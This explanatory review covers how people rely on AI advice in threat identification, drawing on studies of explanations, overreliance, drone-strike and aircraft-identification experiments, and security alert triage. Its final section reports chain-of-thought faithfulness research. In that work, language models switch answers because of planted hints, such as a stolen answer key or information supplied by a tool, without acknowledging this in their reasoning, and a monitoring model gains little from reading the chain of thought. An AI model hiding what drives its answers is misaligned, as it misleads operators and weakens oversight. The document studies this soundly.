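The persuasive explanation leaves accuracy unchanged, but the operator defers to the AI in seven disagreements out of ten instead of three. Researchers who reported only accuracy would conclude that the explanation had no effect. With the explanation that exposes errors, the operator gets 15 right, compared with 12 for the operator alone and 14 for the AI alone. Outperforming both in this way is called complementary performance, and it is the main reason to have both a person and a machine work on a decision.

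A persuasive explanation does more harm the more often the AI is wrong. In the earlier example, 9.5 of the 59 flags are right. If the operator's first judgement is wrong for 40% of the hostile tracks and 40% of the harmless ones, then at the rates in the table, the persuasive explanation would lead the operator to catch about one more hostile track and to treat about 15 more harmless ones as hostile.

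Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that measures of this kind assume a single decision with a known right answer. A threat label fits that assumption better than a long exchange with a language model does.

### Explanations that persuade

Several studies before 2020 reported that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in all of these studies, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with its help. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87.0% of the time. Anything that makes people follow such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

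Bansal's team therefore picked test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a written argument for the logic questions.

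People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone on every task, but adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing the confidence figure alone. The explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the table. This conflicts with Turek's conclusion from DARPA's studies that explanations help more when the system is wrong.

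In a pilot study with beer reviews, people followed the AI's wrong advice more often when the display highlighted only the words that supported its answer. The effect was weaker when the display also highlighted, in another colour, the words that supported the opposite answer. The researchers then built a display that added the opposing words only when the AI was unsure, but it did not significantly improve final accuracy.

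Schemmer's team got a more favourable result with 199 participants, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that LIME had identified as important. Participants with the highlighting switched to correct advice in 38.9% of cases, compared with 29.6% for those without it. They held firm against wrong advice in 69.5% of cases, compared with 71.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. Average trust ratings were 4.40 out of 7 with the highlighting and 4.45 without it, so the change in behaviour would not have shown up in a trust questionnaire.

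The researchers concluded that explanations had reduced underreliance without making people follow the AI indiscriminately. That may be right, but the increase in switching was only borderline significant, and with groups of about 100, the study could have missed a modest rise in overreliance. Final accuracy was 56.3% with explanations and 53.9% without, a difference that was not significant.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) shows the trade-off more clearly. People who saw explanations with examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only which features mattered. But when the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer less often than people who saw no explanation.

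### Making people commit or pause

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggested in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general idea of how good the AI is. They also suggested that people may take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Miller cites research in which people became overconfident even when the explanations contained no useful information. Checking explanations also takes effort. A team at Radboud University analysed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks, as reported in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM.

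Buçinca's team tested cognitive forcing, which means designing a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, suggested replacements, and explained them by giving the estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour.

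Two groups saw all this immediately, and one of them also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three other groups faced forcing. One had to make its own choice first, one had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one had to click a button to see it. A sixth group had no AI.

People in the forcing groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the explanation at once, but they still followed some when they would have done better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a designer who chose a display by user preference would tend to pick a less effective one. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Miller describes the reduction in overreliance as slight and notes that overall performance did not differ significantly.

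A 30-second wait would have used half of the minute the Patriot crew had in 2003. Asking for a judgement first also assumes that the operator has looked at the object before the system flags it, but the flag often draws the operator's attention to the object in the first place. An analyst working through a queue of images could more easily record a judgement before seeing the label.

### What the averages show

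*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies, that found no significant difference in people's performance between AI help with and without explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in 2024 from 106 experiments. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, they analysed more than 300 measured effects and found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly influenced how well people and AI performed together.

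An average effect near zero can result from large effects that cancel out. The persuasive explanation in the table changed four of the operator's 20 final labels, two for the better and two for the worse. Good explanations in some experiments could also offset bad ones in others. So the meta-analyses are good evidence against expecting just any explanation to help, but they do not show that every kind is useless.

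Another limitation is that the participants are often novices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times. Twenty used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The results were mixed, and the review lists both feature-based and example-based explanations among the methods with no effect. Novices may be unable to use an explanation that an expert would find informative, because they have little knowledge to compare it with.

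### Factory workers and radiologists

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested people on work they did for a living. In a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected 200 pictures of electronic products for defects. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI score from 0 (certainly defective) to 100 (certainly faultless). Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be.

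The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on faultless products and accuracy on defective ones. A second experiment used the same design with 113 American radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
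| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Followed correct advice | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory result is the best evidence in this literature that an explanation can help people recognise an AI's mistakes. Workers with heatmaps accepted more correct advice and rejected more wrong advice than workers without them, and took no longer, at about five seconds a picture. Almost three-quarters of them beat the AI's own balanced accuracy of 95.6%. But the sample was small and came from a single shift.

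The radiologists improved for a different reason. With heatmaps, they accepted more of the AI's correct advice but overruled less of its wrong advice, the same pattern Bansal's team had found among the public. They were more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. They found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, so the whole gain came from correctly clearing more healthy patients. The published averages imply that they cleared about 77% of healthy X-rays with heatmaps, compared with 68% without.

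Fewer false alarms are a benefit in both radiology and air defence. But the radiologists' result is not evidence that an explanation will alert experts to the AI's errors.

### Whether the user can check the advice

Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed in 2023 that people weigh the effort of working through an explanation against what they expect to gain from it. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, present this as a possible reason why earlier results were so mixed. In the experiments by Vasconcelos's team, explanations reduced overreliance once they made checking cheap. As an inequality, checking is worthwhile when

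P(advice is wrong) × P(the check reveals it) × cost of the mistake > effort of checking

Suppose the advice is wrong 10% of the time, a check would reveal 80% of those errors, and a mistake is as bad as losing 100 seconds of work. Checking is then worth up to eight seconds per case. A sensible person will skip an explanation that takes 20 seconds to work through and use one that takes two. Higher stakes should therefore encourage checking. For example, Raees and Papangelis suggest that people have more reason to check the AI when a mistake could mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

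The factory experiment fits this account well. The heatmap showed the worker where to look, and the reference picture showed what that spot should look like. If the component was there and undamaged, the AI was wrong. A radiologist also learned where to look, but could not use a reference picture to determine whether a faint shadow was a lesion. Readers of the hotel reviews could see which words the AI had based its judgment on, but could not determine from anything on the screen whether the writer had stayed at the hotel.

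Other results show that visible evidence is not enough. Although examples are easy to look at, people who saw them were worse at resisting wrong advice. The logic questions contained everything needed to check the answer, but people had to work through the argument to check it, and an argument for a wrong answer can sound convincing.

A check is useful if it gives a different result when the advice is wrong. The radar match in the earlier example met this condition. A highlighted spot with a missing component also meets it, but a similar-looking example may not.

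This account is plausible but not established, because it draws mainly on comparisons between studies that also differed in their participants, tasks and AI accuracy. Microsoft's (2024) review of about 50 papers gives the account some support for generative AI, listing explanations designed to help users verify an output among the methods that reduce overreliance.

On this account, an explanation of a threat identification is more useful if it points to something the operator can compare with independent information. For example, an operator can check "The transponder code came from this position" against the aircraft's track, but has nothing on the console to compare with "Speed contributed 0.40 to the score".

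### Evidence for and against several hypotheses

Miller proposed in 2023 that decision support systems should often stop making recommendations. When people face something puzzling, they form hypotheses, look for evidence for and against each, and settle on the one that fits best. A system that begins with an answer can fix their attention on it, and its explanation mostly gives reasons for that answer. Under Miller's alternative, called evaluative AI, the person chooses which hypotheses to examine and the system presents the evidence for and against each.

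On the *Vincennes*, such a display could have listed the Mode III replies and the climb as evidence for an airliner, and the late departure and unanswered radio warnings as evidence against one. It would still have listed the misleading Mode II reply as evidence for an F-14, so the captain would have had to weigh that reply against the climb.

Miller also warns against designs that try to override intuition, because experienced people often use it to find good options quickly. His system would let them test a hunch. He asked an audience to choose between a friend who gives a verdict with reasons and one who only gives evidence about the listener's ideas, and three of more than 100 people preferred the verdict. Their preference is weak evidence that his design would improve decisions, since Buçinca's participants disliked the designs that helped them most. Miller limits the proposal to infrequent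 decisions with serious consequences and enough time to explore the options.

His 2023 paper argued for the idea but reported no experiment on its finished form, though other studies have tested parts of it. In Bansal's pilot, showing words for both answers reduced overreliance compared with showing words for only one, but overall accuracy was slightly higher with one.

Gong's team showed people claims about COVID-19 and politics with an explanation based on each claim's wording, an explanation based on its source and how it had spread, or both. People detected misinformation more accurately when the two explanations agreed, but when the explanations conflicted, people did no better than with none. Some examined the conflicting evidence more closely, while others used whichever explanation supported what they already believed. Evaluative AI may have the same problem, although Miller's system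 would let users choose their hypotheses, which Gong's participants could not do.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared one combined recommendation with separate advice based on each type of data, and gave some participants explanations in words. Explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and 3.8 points with separate advice. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%). Separate advice made people less likely to correct the AI when it was wrong, so a more detailed display can increase overreliance.

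The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) at Northwestern University has adapted SHAP to highlight information that complements what the human decision-maker already uses. An ordinary attribution emphasizes whatever influenced the model most, even if the operator has already taken it into account. On the *Vincennes*, highlighting the airliner's altitude would have been more useful.

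## Experiments on threat identification with AI advice, 2023 to 2026

Most people in the experiments described so far judged reviews, meals or medical images. Since 2023, several research teams have asked people to identify threats instead, for example by judging whether a building holds enemy fighters, which air force a plane belongs to, or whether an alert marks a real attack on a network. The experiments on physical threats gave people only a label, so they measure what people do with unexplained advice, while those on network threats also gave explanations.

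### Random advice about whom to strike

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. On each of 12 flights, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Every photograph carried a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant answered from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its answer, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

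The robot answered at random, contradicting the participant on half of the flights regardless of the correct answer, so it was wrong half the time. It had introduced itself as fallible, and participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The first experiment used 135 students, who met the robot in person or as a projection, and the second used 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online adults |
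|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with them, the online adults did worse than if they had flipped a coin. If people are right 65% of the time and a robot objects at random, about 65% of its objections are mistaken. Participants would have done best to ignore every objection, but they could not know that.

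The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box. A plain label on a console could therefore be nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

The participants had some reason to switch to the robot's answer. The symbol on the photograph had disappeared, so they could check that answer only against their memory. Those who switched had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs. The online adults also rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves. Switching is reasonable for anyone who is unsure and believes an adviser is better. The participants' mistake was believing this when their only evidence was the robot's claim that it could process such images. The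 students in the 2003 soldier-detection experiments lost that kind of trust in their aid once they saw it make errors.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise. The experiment is good evidence about how much people trust an unfamiliar system when they can't check it, but much weaker evidence about operators who have used one system for months and can consult a radar track.

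### Whose aircraft is it?

Participants in the aircraft task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) could see some of the evidence on the screen. Horowitz and Kahn recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city residents.

In the task described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds an adviser then gave an identification, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers varied whether they called the adviser an AI or a human analyst,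 and whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing. Half of the types of advice in the design were wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn found that how much people relied on the AI's advice depended on their background in AI, measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background were slightly inclined to reject the advice. People with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

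The experiment compared different people and did not train anyone, so it can't establish how training affects overreliance. If the same curve applied to training, a brief introduction to AI could leave an operator more prone to overreliance than no introduction. High scores on the scale are also weak evidence of expertise, because they came mainly from familiarity and experience. The knowledge questions were so hard that only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered them correctly.

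Horowitz and Kahn justified studying members of the public by arguing that fairly junior military personnel would do this kind of identification, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. Kahn and colleagues later tested that assumption by giving the task to officer cadets.

### Alert fatigue

In a security operations centre, staff watch an organisation's computers for attacks and face a queue of threats. *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual process. Tools that monitor computers and network traffic produce low-level alerts. A central system combines and ranks them, and an analyst in a triage centre decides which are real. Others then repair the damage or investigate it. Both the monitoring tools and the central system can use machine learning, so the analyst may receive one opaque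 output built from several others.

Mink and colleagues interviewed security practitioners about these tools and their explanations. Eight of the interviewees took malicious software apart to see how it works and eight looked for weaknesses in systems, but only four analysed alerts. Someone dissecting a program can study an explanation for much longer than someone working through a queue of alerts. The practitioners' opinions of explanations are useful to designers, but the interviews did not measure whether explanations lead to better decisions.

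Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and judgement that comes from handling more alerts, most of them false, than people can properly examine. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe it with three quantities: the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the share of harmless alerts that analysts call malicious, and the fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. Fatigue sets in when any of these exceeds what the centre can tolerate.

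An analyst with 1,440 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 20 seconds for each. With 5,760 alerts, the analyst has five seconds, and an explanation that takes ten seconds to read is useless unless it lets the analyst skip other work. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts cope by suppressing whole categories of alert, skimming by severity, or relying too heavily on the tool's severity score. Attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots.

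Nearly all the alerts may be false. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At 20 seconds an alert, an analyst there would work about 56 hours, or seven shifts, for each alert linked to a real attack. An operator who has dismissed thousands of false alerts in a row can easily dismiss the next one without reading its explanation.

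A missed attack usually costs much more than a needless investigation, so analysts should not wait until an attack is likely. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) give the standard rule, which is to investigate further when

P(real attack) ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a false alert, the threshold for investigating is 1/11, or about 9%. At a base rate of 0.01%, an alert with no other evidence would be worth investigating only if a missed attack were about 10,000 times as bad. A clue eight times as common in real attacks as in false alerts, like the radar match in the earlier example, raises the chance of an attack from 0.01% to only about 0.08%. At this base rate, removing false alerts before they reach the analyst may help more than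 explaining each one. Chowdhury and Tanvir also compared ways of displaying confidence, but they used fixed decision rules in place of analysts, so their results are not evidence about people.

### Auditing alerts from a drone network

Nguyen and colleagues tested their intrusion detector for drone networks on 57 people. All had experience with AI or machine learning, but the researchers did not require experience in drone operation or security. Each participant checked the same 20 alerts after the event to judge whether the system's verdict was right and explain the cause of the intrusion.

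The researchers picked the alerts so that the system was right on 14 and wrong on six. They included some wrong verdicts with high confidence and some right ones with low confidence, to stop participants from relying on the confidence score alone. Participants recorded a judgement, used their assigned display, and then made a final decision.

One group of 19 saw only the verdict. A second had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals, the what-if tool, and graphs of how each measurement generally affects the chance of an attack. The third could ask questions of an assistant, based on the language model Llama 3.1, that ran the same analyses and summarised the results in sentences.

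| Average per participant | Verdict only | Dashboard | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions correct | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Final decisions that matched the system | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first judgement | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Kept a right first judgement against wrong advice | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

A person who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70. People who saw only the verdict scored lower than that, those with the assistant scored almost the same, and those with the dashboard scored slightly higher. Most of the gain in accuracy could therefore have come from agreeing more often with a system that was usually right.

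The averages allow a closer look, assuming that each final decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict. Without explanations, people accepted 14.8 of the 20 verdicts and made 12.4 correct decisions. Accepting a right verdict adds one to both totals, so the gap of 2.4 must be the number of wrong verdicts they accepted minus the number they rejected. There were six wrong verdicts, which means that they accepted 4.2 and rejected 1.8. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

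| Average number of verdicts accepted | Verdict only | Dashboard | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 14 right verdicts | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Of the 6 wrong verdicts | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

On these figures, the dashboard helped people accept right verdicts without making them accept more wrong ones. This looks better than the fall in the self-reliance score, the share who kept a right first judgement, from 0.57 to 0.29. The two results can both be true if some people first accepted a wrong verdict and then rejected it after using the dashboard, because the score leaves those cases out. With the assistant, people accepted as many right verdicts as with the dashboard, but somewhat more wrong ones.

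Participants nevertheless rated the assistant's explanations slightly higher, at 4.10 versus 3.90 for the dashboard. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent sentences made the advice easier to accept and uncertainty easier to overlook, while the dashboard's raw data encouraged people to check. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

Some of the published test statistics look too large. The researchers compared the three groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, whose statistic, H, grows as the groups differ more relative to the spread within them. For three groups, an H above about 6 is conventionally significant. The H of 9.09 for accuracy is roughly what the reported averages and spreads imply for 57 people. Three other values are much higher than expected: 38.26 rather than about 10 for keeping a right first judgement, 33.66 rather than about 9 for agreement, and 11.01 rather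 than about 1.4 for switching to right advice. The analysis may have treated repeated decisions by the same person as if they came from different people.

With the smaller, approximate estimates, the overall fall in self-reliance would still be statistically significant, but the improvement in accepting correct advice would not. The difference between the dashboard and the assistant is also uncertain, because the gap in self-reliance (0.29 against 0.11) is only about one and a half times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. Researchers usually look for about twice the standard error. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that explanations can make people give up correct judgements, but poor evidence that a conversation is worse than a dashboard.

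### Professional analysts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four displays in a study of 24 people, half of them security analysts and half graduate students with a security background. Each person classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each display, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

| Display | Correct | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0 to 100) |
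|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence, with written reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

These differences are large, but the design makes them hard to interpret. Every condition included a confidence figure, an explanation, or both, so there was no condition without either for comparison. Rajhans does not report how often the AI was wrong, so a person who accepted every recommendation might have scored above 82% or far below it. Each percentage is based on only 96 decisions. The paper's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust, which cannot show whether the trust was deserved. Rajhans, who managed software engineering at the security company Palo Alto Networks, advises treating the results as preliminary.

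In one of her counterfactuals, the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. An analyst can look up that address, which may help explain why counterfactuals did well. But counterfactuals took 4.5 seconds longer per alert than written reasons, which adds 75 minutes over 1,000 alerts. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, a risk that Nguyen and colleagues also saw in their assistant.

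Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, observed six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency working on real cases in 16 sessions, most of which lasted 75 to 120 minutes. The analysts used a tool that ranks past crimes by the probability that the offender in the case under investigation also committed them. Beside each probability, the tool showed how much each of five features contributed to it, such as the distance between the crimes and the similarity of the offender's behaviour.

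Analysts used more than the ranking. A separate grid, which did not use the AI's predictions, listed the behaviours that two crimes had in common. Analysts opened it at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions, though in two others one analyst opened it only once, for less than 20 seconds. Eye tracking showed that analysts looked most often at the case reference numbers, which they used to find the crimes in other databases. Participants also noticed when a fault put incorrect data into one of the tool's charts.

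Unlike Holbrook's participants, these analysts had time, expertise and independent records. But two researchers sat in the room, which may have made the analysts check more carefully than usual, and the team evaluating the tool had helped to build it. The study is evidence that experts will check AI output when their work allows it. It did not measure whether the analysts linked the right crimes, so it provides no evidence on whether checking improved their decisions.

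### From volunteers to trained crews

The most direct comparison between the public and military trainees comes from the aircraft task. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave it to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated switching rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

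This is encouraging, but training is only one possible reason for the gap between the cadets and the public. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified only 52%, about what guessing would achieve with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The statistical adjustment only partly corrects for this. The public also did the task three years before the cadets, in nine countries, and included far more women. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training made the difference.

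They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that military education did not reduce underreliance. The number of rounds casts doubt on the 45% figure. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the design would produce about 524 rounds, and the table lists 516. Random advice would contradict the first answer in only about half of them. The table therefore probably includes rounds in which a cadet already agreed with correct advice and had nothing to change, although the paper says that it left out rounds in which the advice did not contradict the first answer. If so, the 45% greatly overstates how often people rejected good advice.

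Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a case of underreliance, writing that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected this. According to the official investigation, however, Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, even though the tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were responding to a claim about reliability that was uninformative in the experiment. On a real console, their trust would be well calibrated only if the claim were true.

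Error rates also make these results hard to apply to crews. The advice in the aircraft task and in Holbrook's experiments was wrong about half the time, and Nguyen's system was wrong on 30% of alerts. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A crew whose system has been right for months may therefore be more likely to follow its next error than a volunteer who has just started receiving unreliable advice. An analyst flooded with false alerts may have the opposite problem and dismiss a true one, so a single laboratory figure for overreliance cannot describe both the crew and the analyst.

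Experiments tend to end before fatigue or habit sets in, and field evidence is scarce. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 main studies of alert screening, and only nine used real operational data or a working deployment.

The tendency to follow an unexplained label when there is nothing to check it against probably extends to trained operators. Students and adults of many ages both showed it, and a trained operator with a blank display is in much the same position. The percentages should not be applied to operators, because they depend on how hard the task is, how often the advice is wrong and what people have heard about the system. Training can increase or reduce reliance. West Point teaches its cadets about the responsible use of AI, while the Army had taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust their system.

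## Language models that write out their reasons, 2023 to 2026

Language models can generate reasons for their answers in ordinary language, but these reasons don't necessarily solve the problem of opacity. A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Asked why it labelled a contact hostile, it might reply that the aircraft is descending towards the ship, has ignored two radio calls and took off from a military airfield. An operator can understand this without training in machine learning. But the network generates the reasons in the same way as the label, by predicting likely text, and nothing in this process guarantees that they describe the calculation behind the label.

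### Working, justifications and summaries

An operator may see three kinds of text from a language model. A chain of thought is the working that the model writes before it answers. Each token depends on the text before it, so the working can influence the answer. A justification comes after the answer and cannot change it. The third kind is a summary of another tool's output, where a method such as SHAP does the analysis and the language model only puts the result into words, as the assistant in the drone study did.

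In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn that such summaries can distort an accurate analysis by leaving things out, reading too much into it or inventing causes. They recommend fixed output formats and a separate check of the text.

Developers who build software on Anthropic's Claude models never receive the raw chain of thought. According to Anthropic, the "thinking" text they get is a summary, and many models omit even that by default. An operator using such software could read what looks like the model's reasoning without knowing what the summary left out.

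### The hint test

Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer and count how often the written reasoning acknowledges the hint:

acknowledgment rate = (switched to the hinted answer, and the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (switched to the hinted answer)

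Suppose the file on a radar contact includes a note from the previous shift that reads "probably hostile". The note changes the model's label from civilian to hostile, but the model's written reasoning mentions only speed and altitude. The operator reads a sensible argument from sensor data and never learns that a colleague's guess changed the label.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method of testing models with hints to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that hints such as an answer attributed to an expert changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to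 be longer than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of completeness.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions, and the hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was not strongly related to model size.

These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but the tests differed. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier result. Young's hints were more explicit, his definition of acknowledgment was broader, and the supplier may have updated the model.

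The result also depends on the method used to judge the reasoning, and Young used two. In the first, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second was a keyword search, followed by a panel of three language models when the search found nothing.

| Acknowledgment rate by hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
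| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the grading software expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All of these | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor's opinion has the highest acknowledgment rate with the keyword search and the second-lowest with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. This is probably because the keyword search counted any mention of a professor, even if the reasoning then presented the professor's answer as the result of an independent argument. Young concludes that models acknowledge social pressure less often than rule-breaking, but for the professor hint this holds only with Claude Sonnet 4.

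Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to choose an answer, not to explain what had influenced them. Either way, an operator who saw only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

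### Hints that arrive with the data

A system that identifies threats would get much of its evidence from databases and sensor feeds, not from the operator's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the source of information matters. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, and then asked for advice on questions like a county vote on resettling refugees. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool.

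When a model's answer followed the preference, its reasoning was less likely to include an explicit decision to do so if the information came from the tool. This was true of every model, with gaps ranging from 8 to 77 percentage points. Explicit decisions were also less common when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when it received a summary.

The researchers then used another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, as a monitor to score how far each answer in transcripts from eight of the models had followed a preference. When shown one transcript whose answer had followed a preference and one whose answer had not, the monitor scored the first higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the chain of thought improved this by one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, but had no detectable effect when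 the preference came from a tool. It helped a weaker monitor slightly in both cases.

Telling models to name the source of every piece of information narrowed the gap between user and tool in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less open about the user's message. Designers therefore cannot count on this instruction to fix the problem. The questions were about opinions, though, and the rates could differ for factual questions, such as whether an aircraft is an airliner.

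### What a missing hint proves

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test because reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. A network's calculation is spread over a huge number of units, so any short text about it has to leave something out.

Researchers took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been using the written reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% of cases in one.

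They also generated many chains for the same question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it reached about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for two others. When the hint was hidden in metadata or formatting, generating more chains made little difference. These results support their distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning, but they offer little help to an operator, who sees only one chain, which may omit the fact that decided the label.

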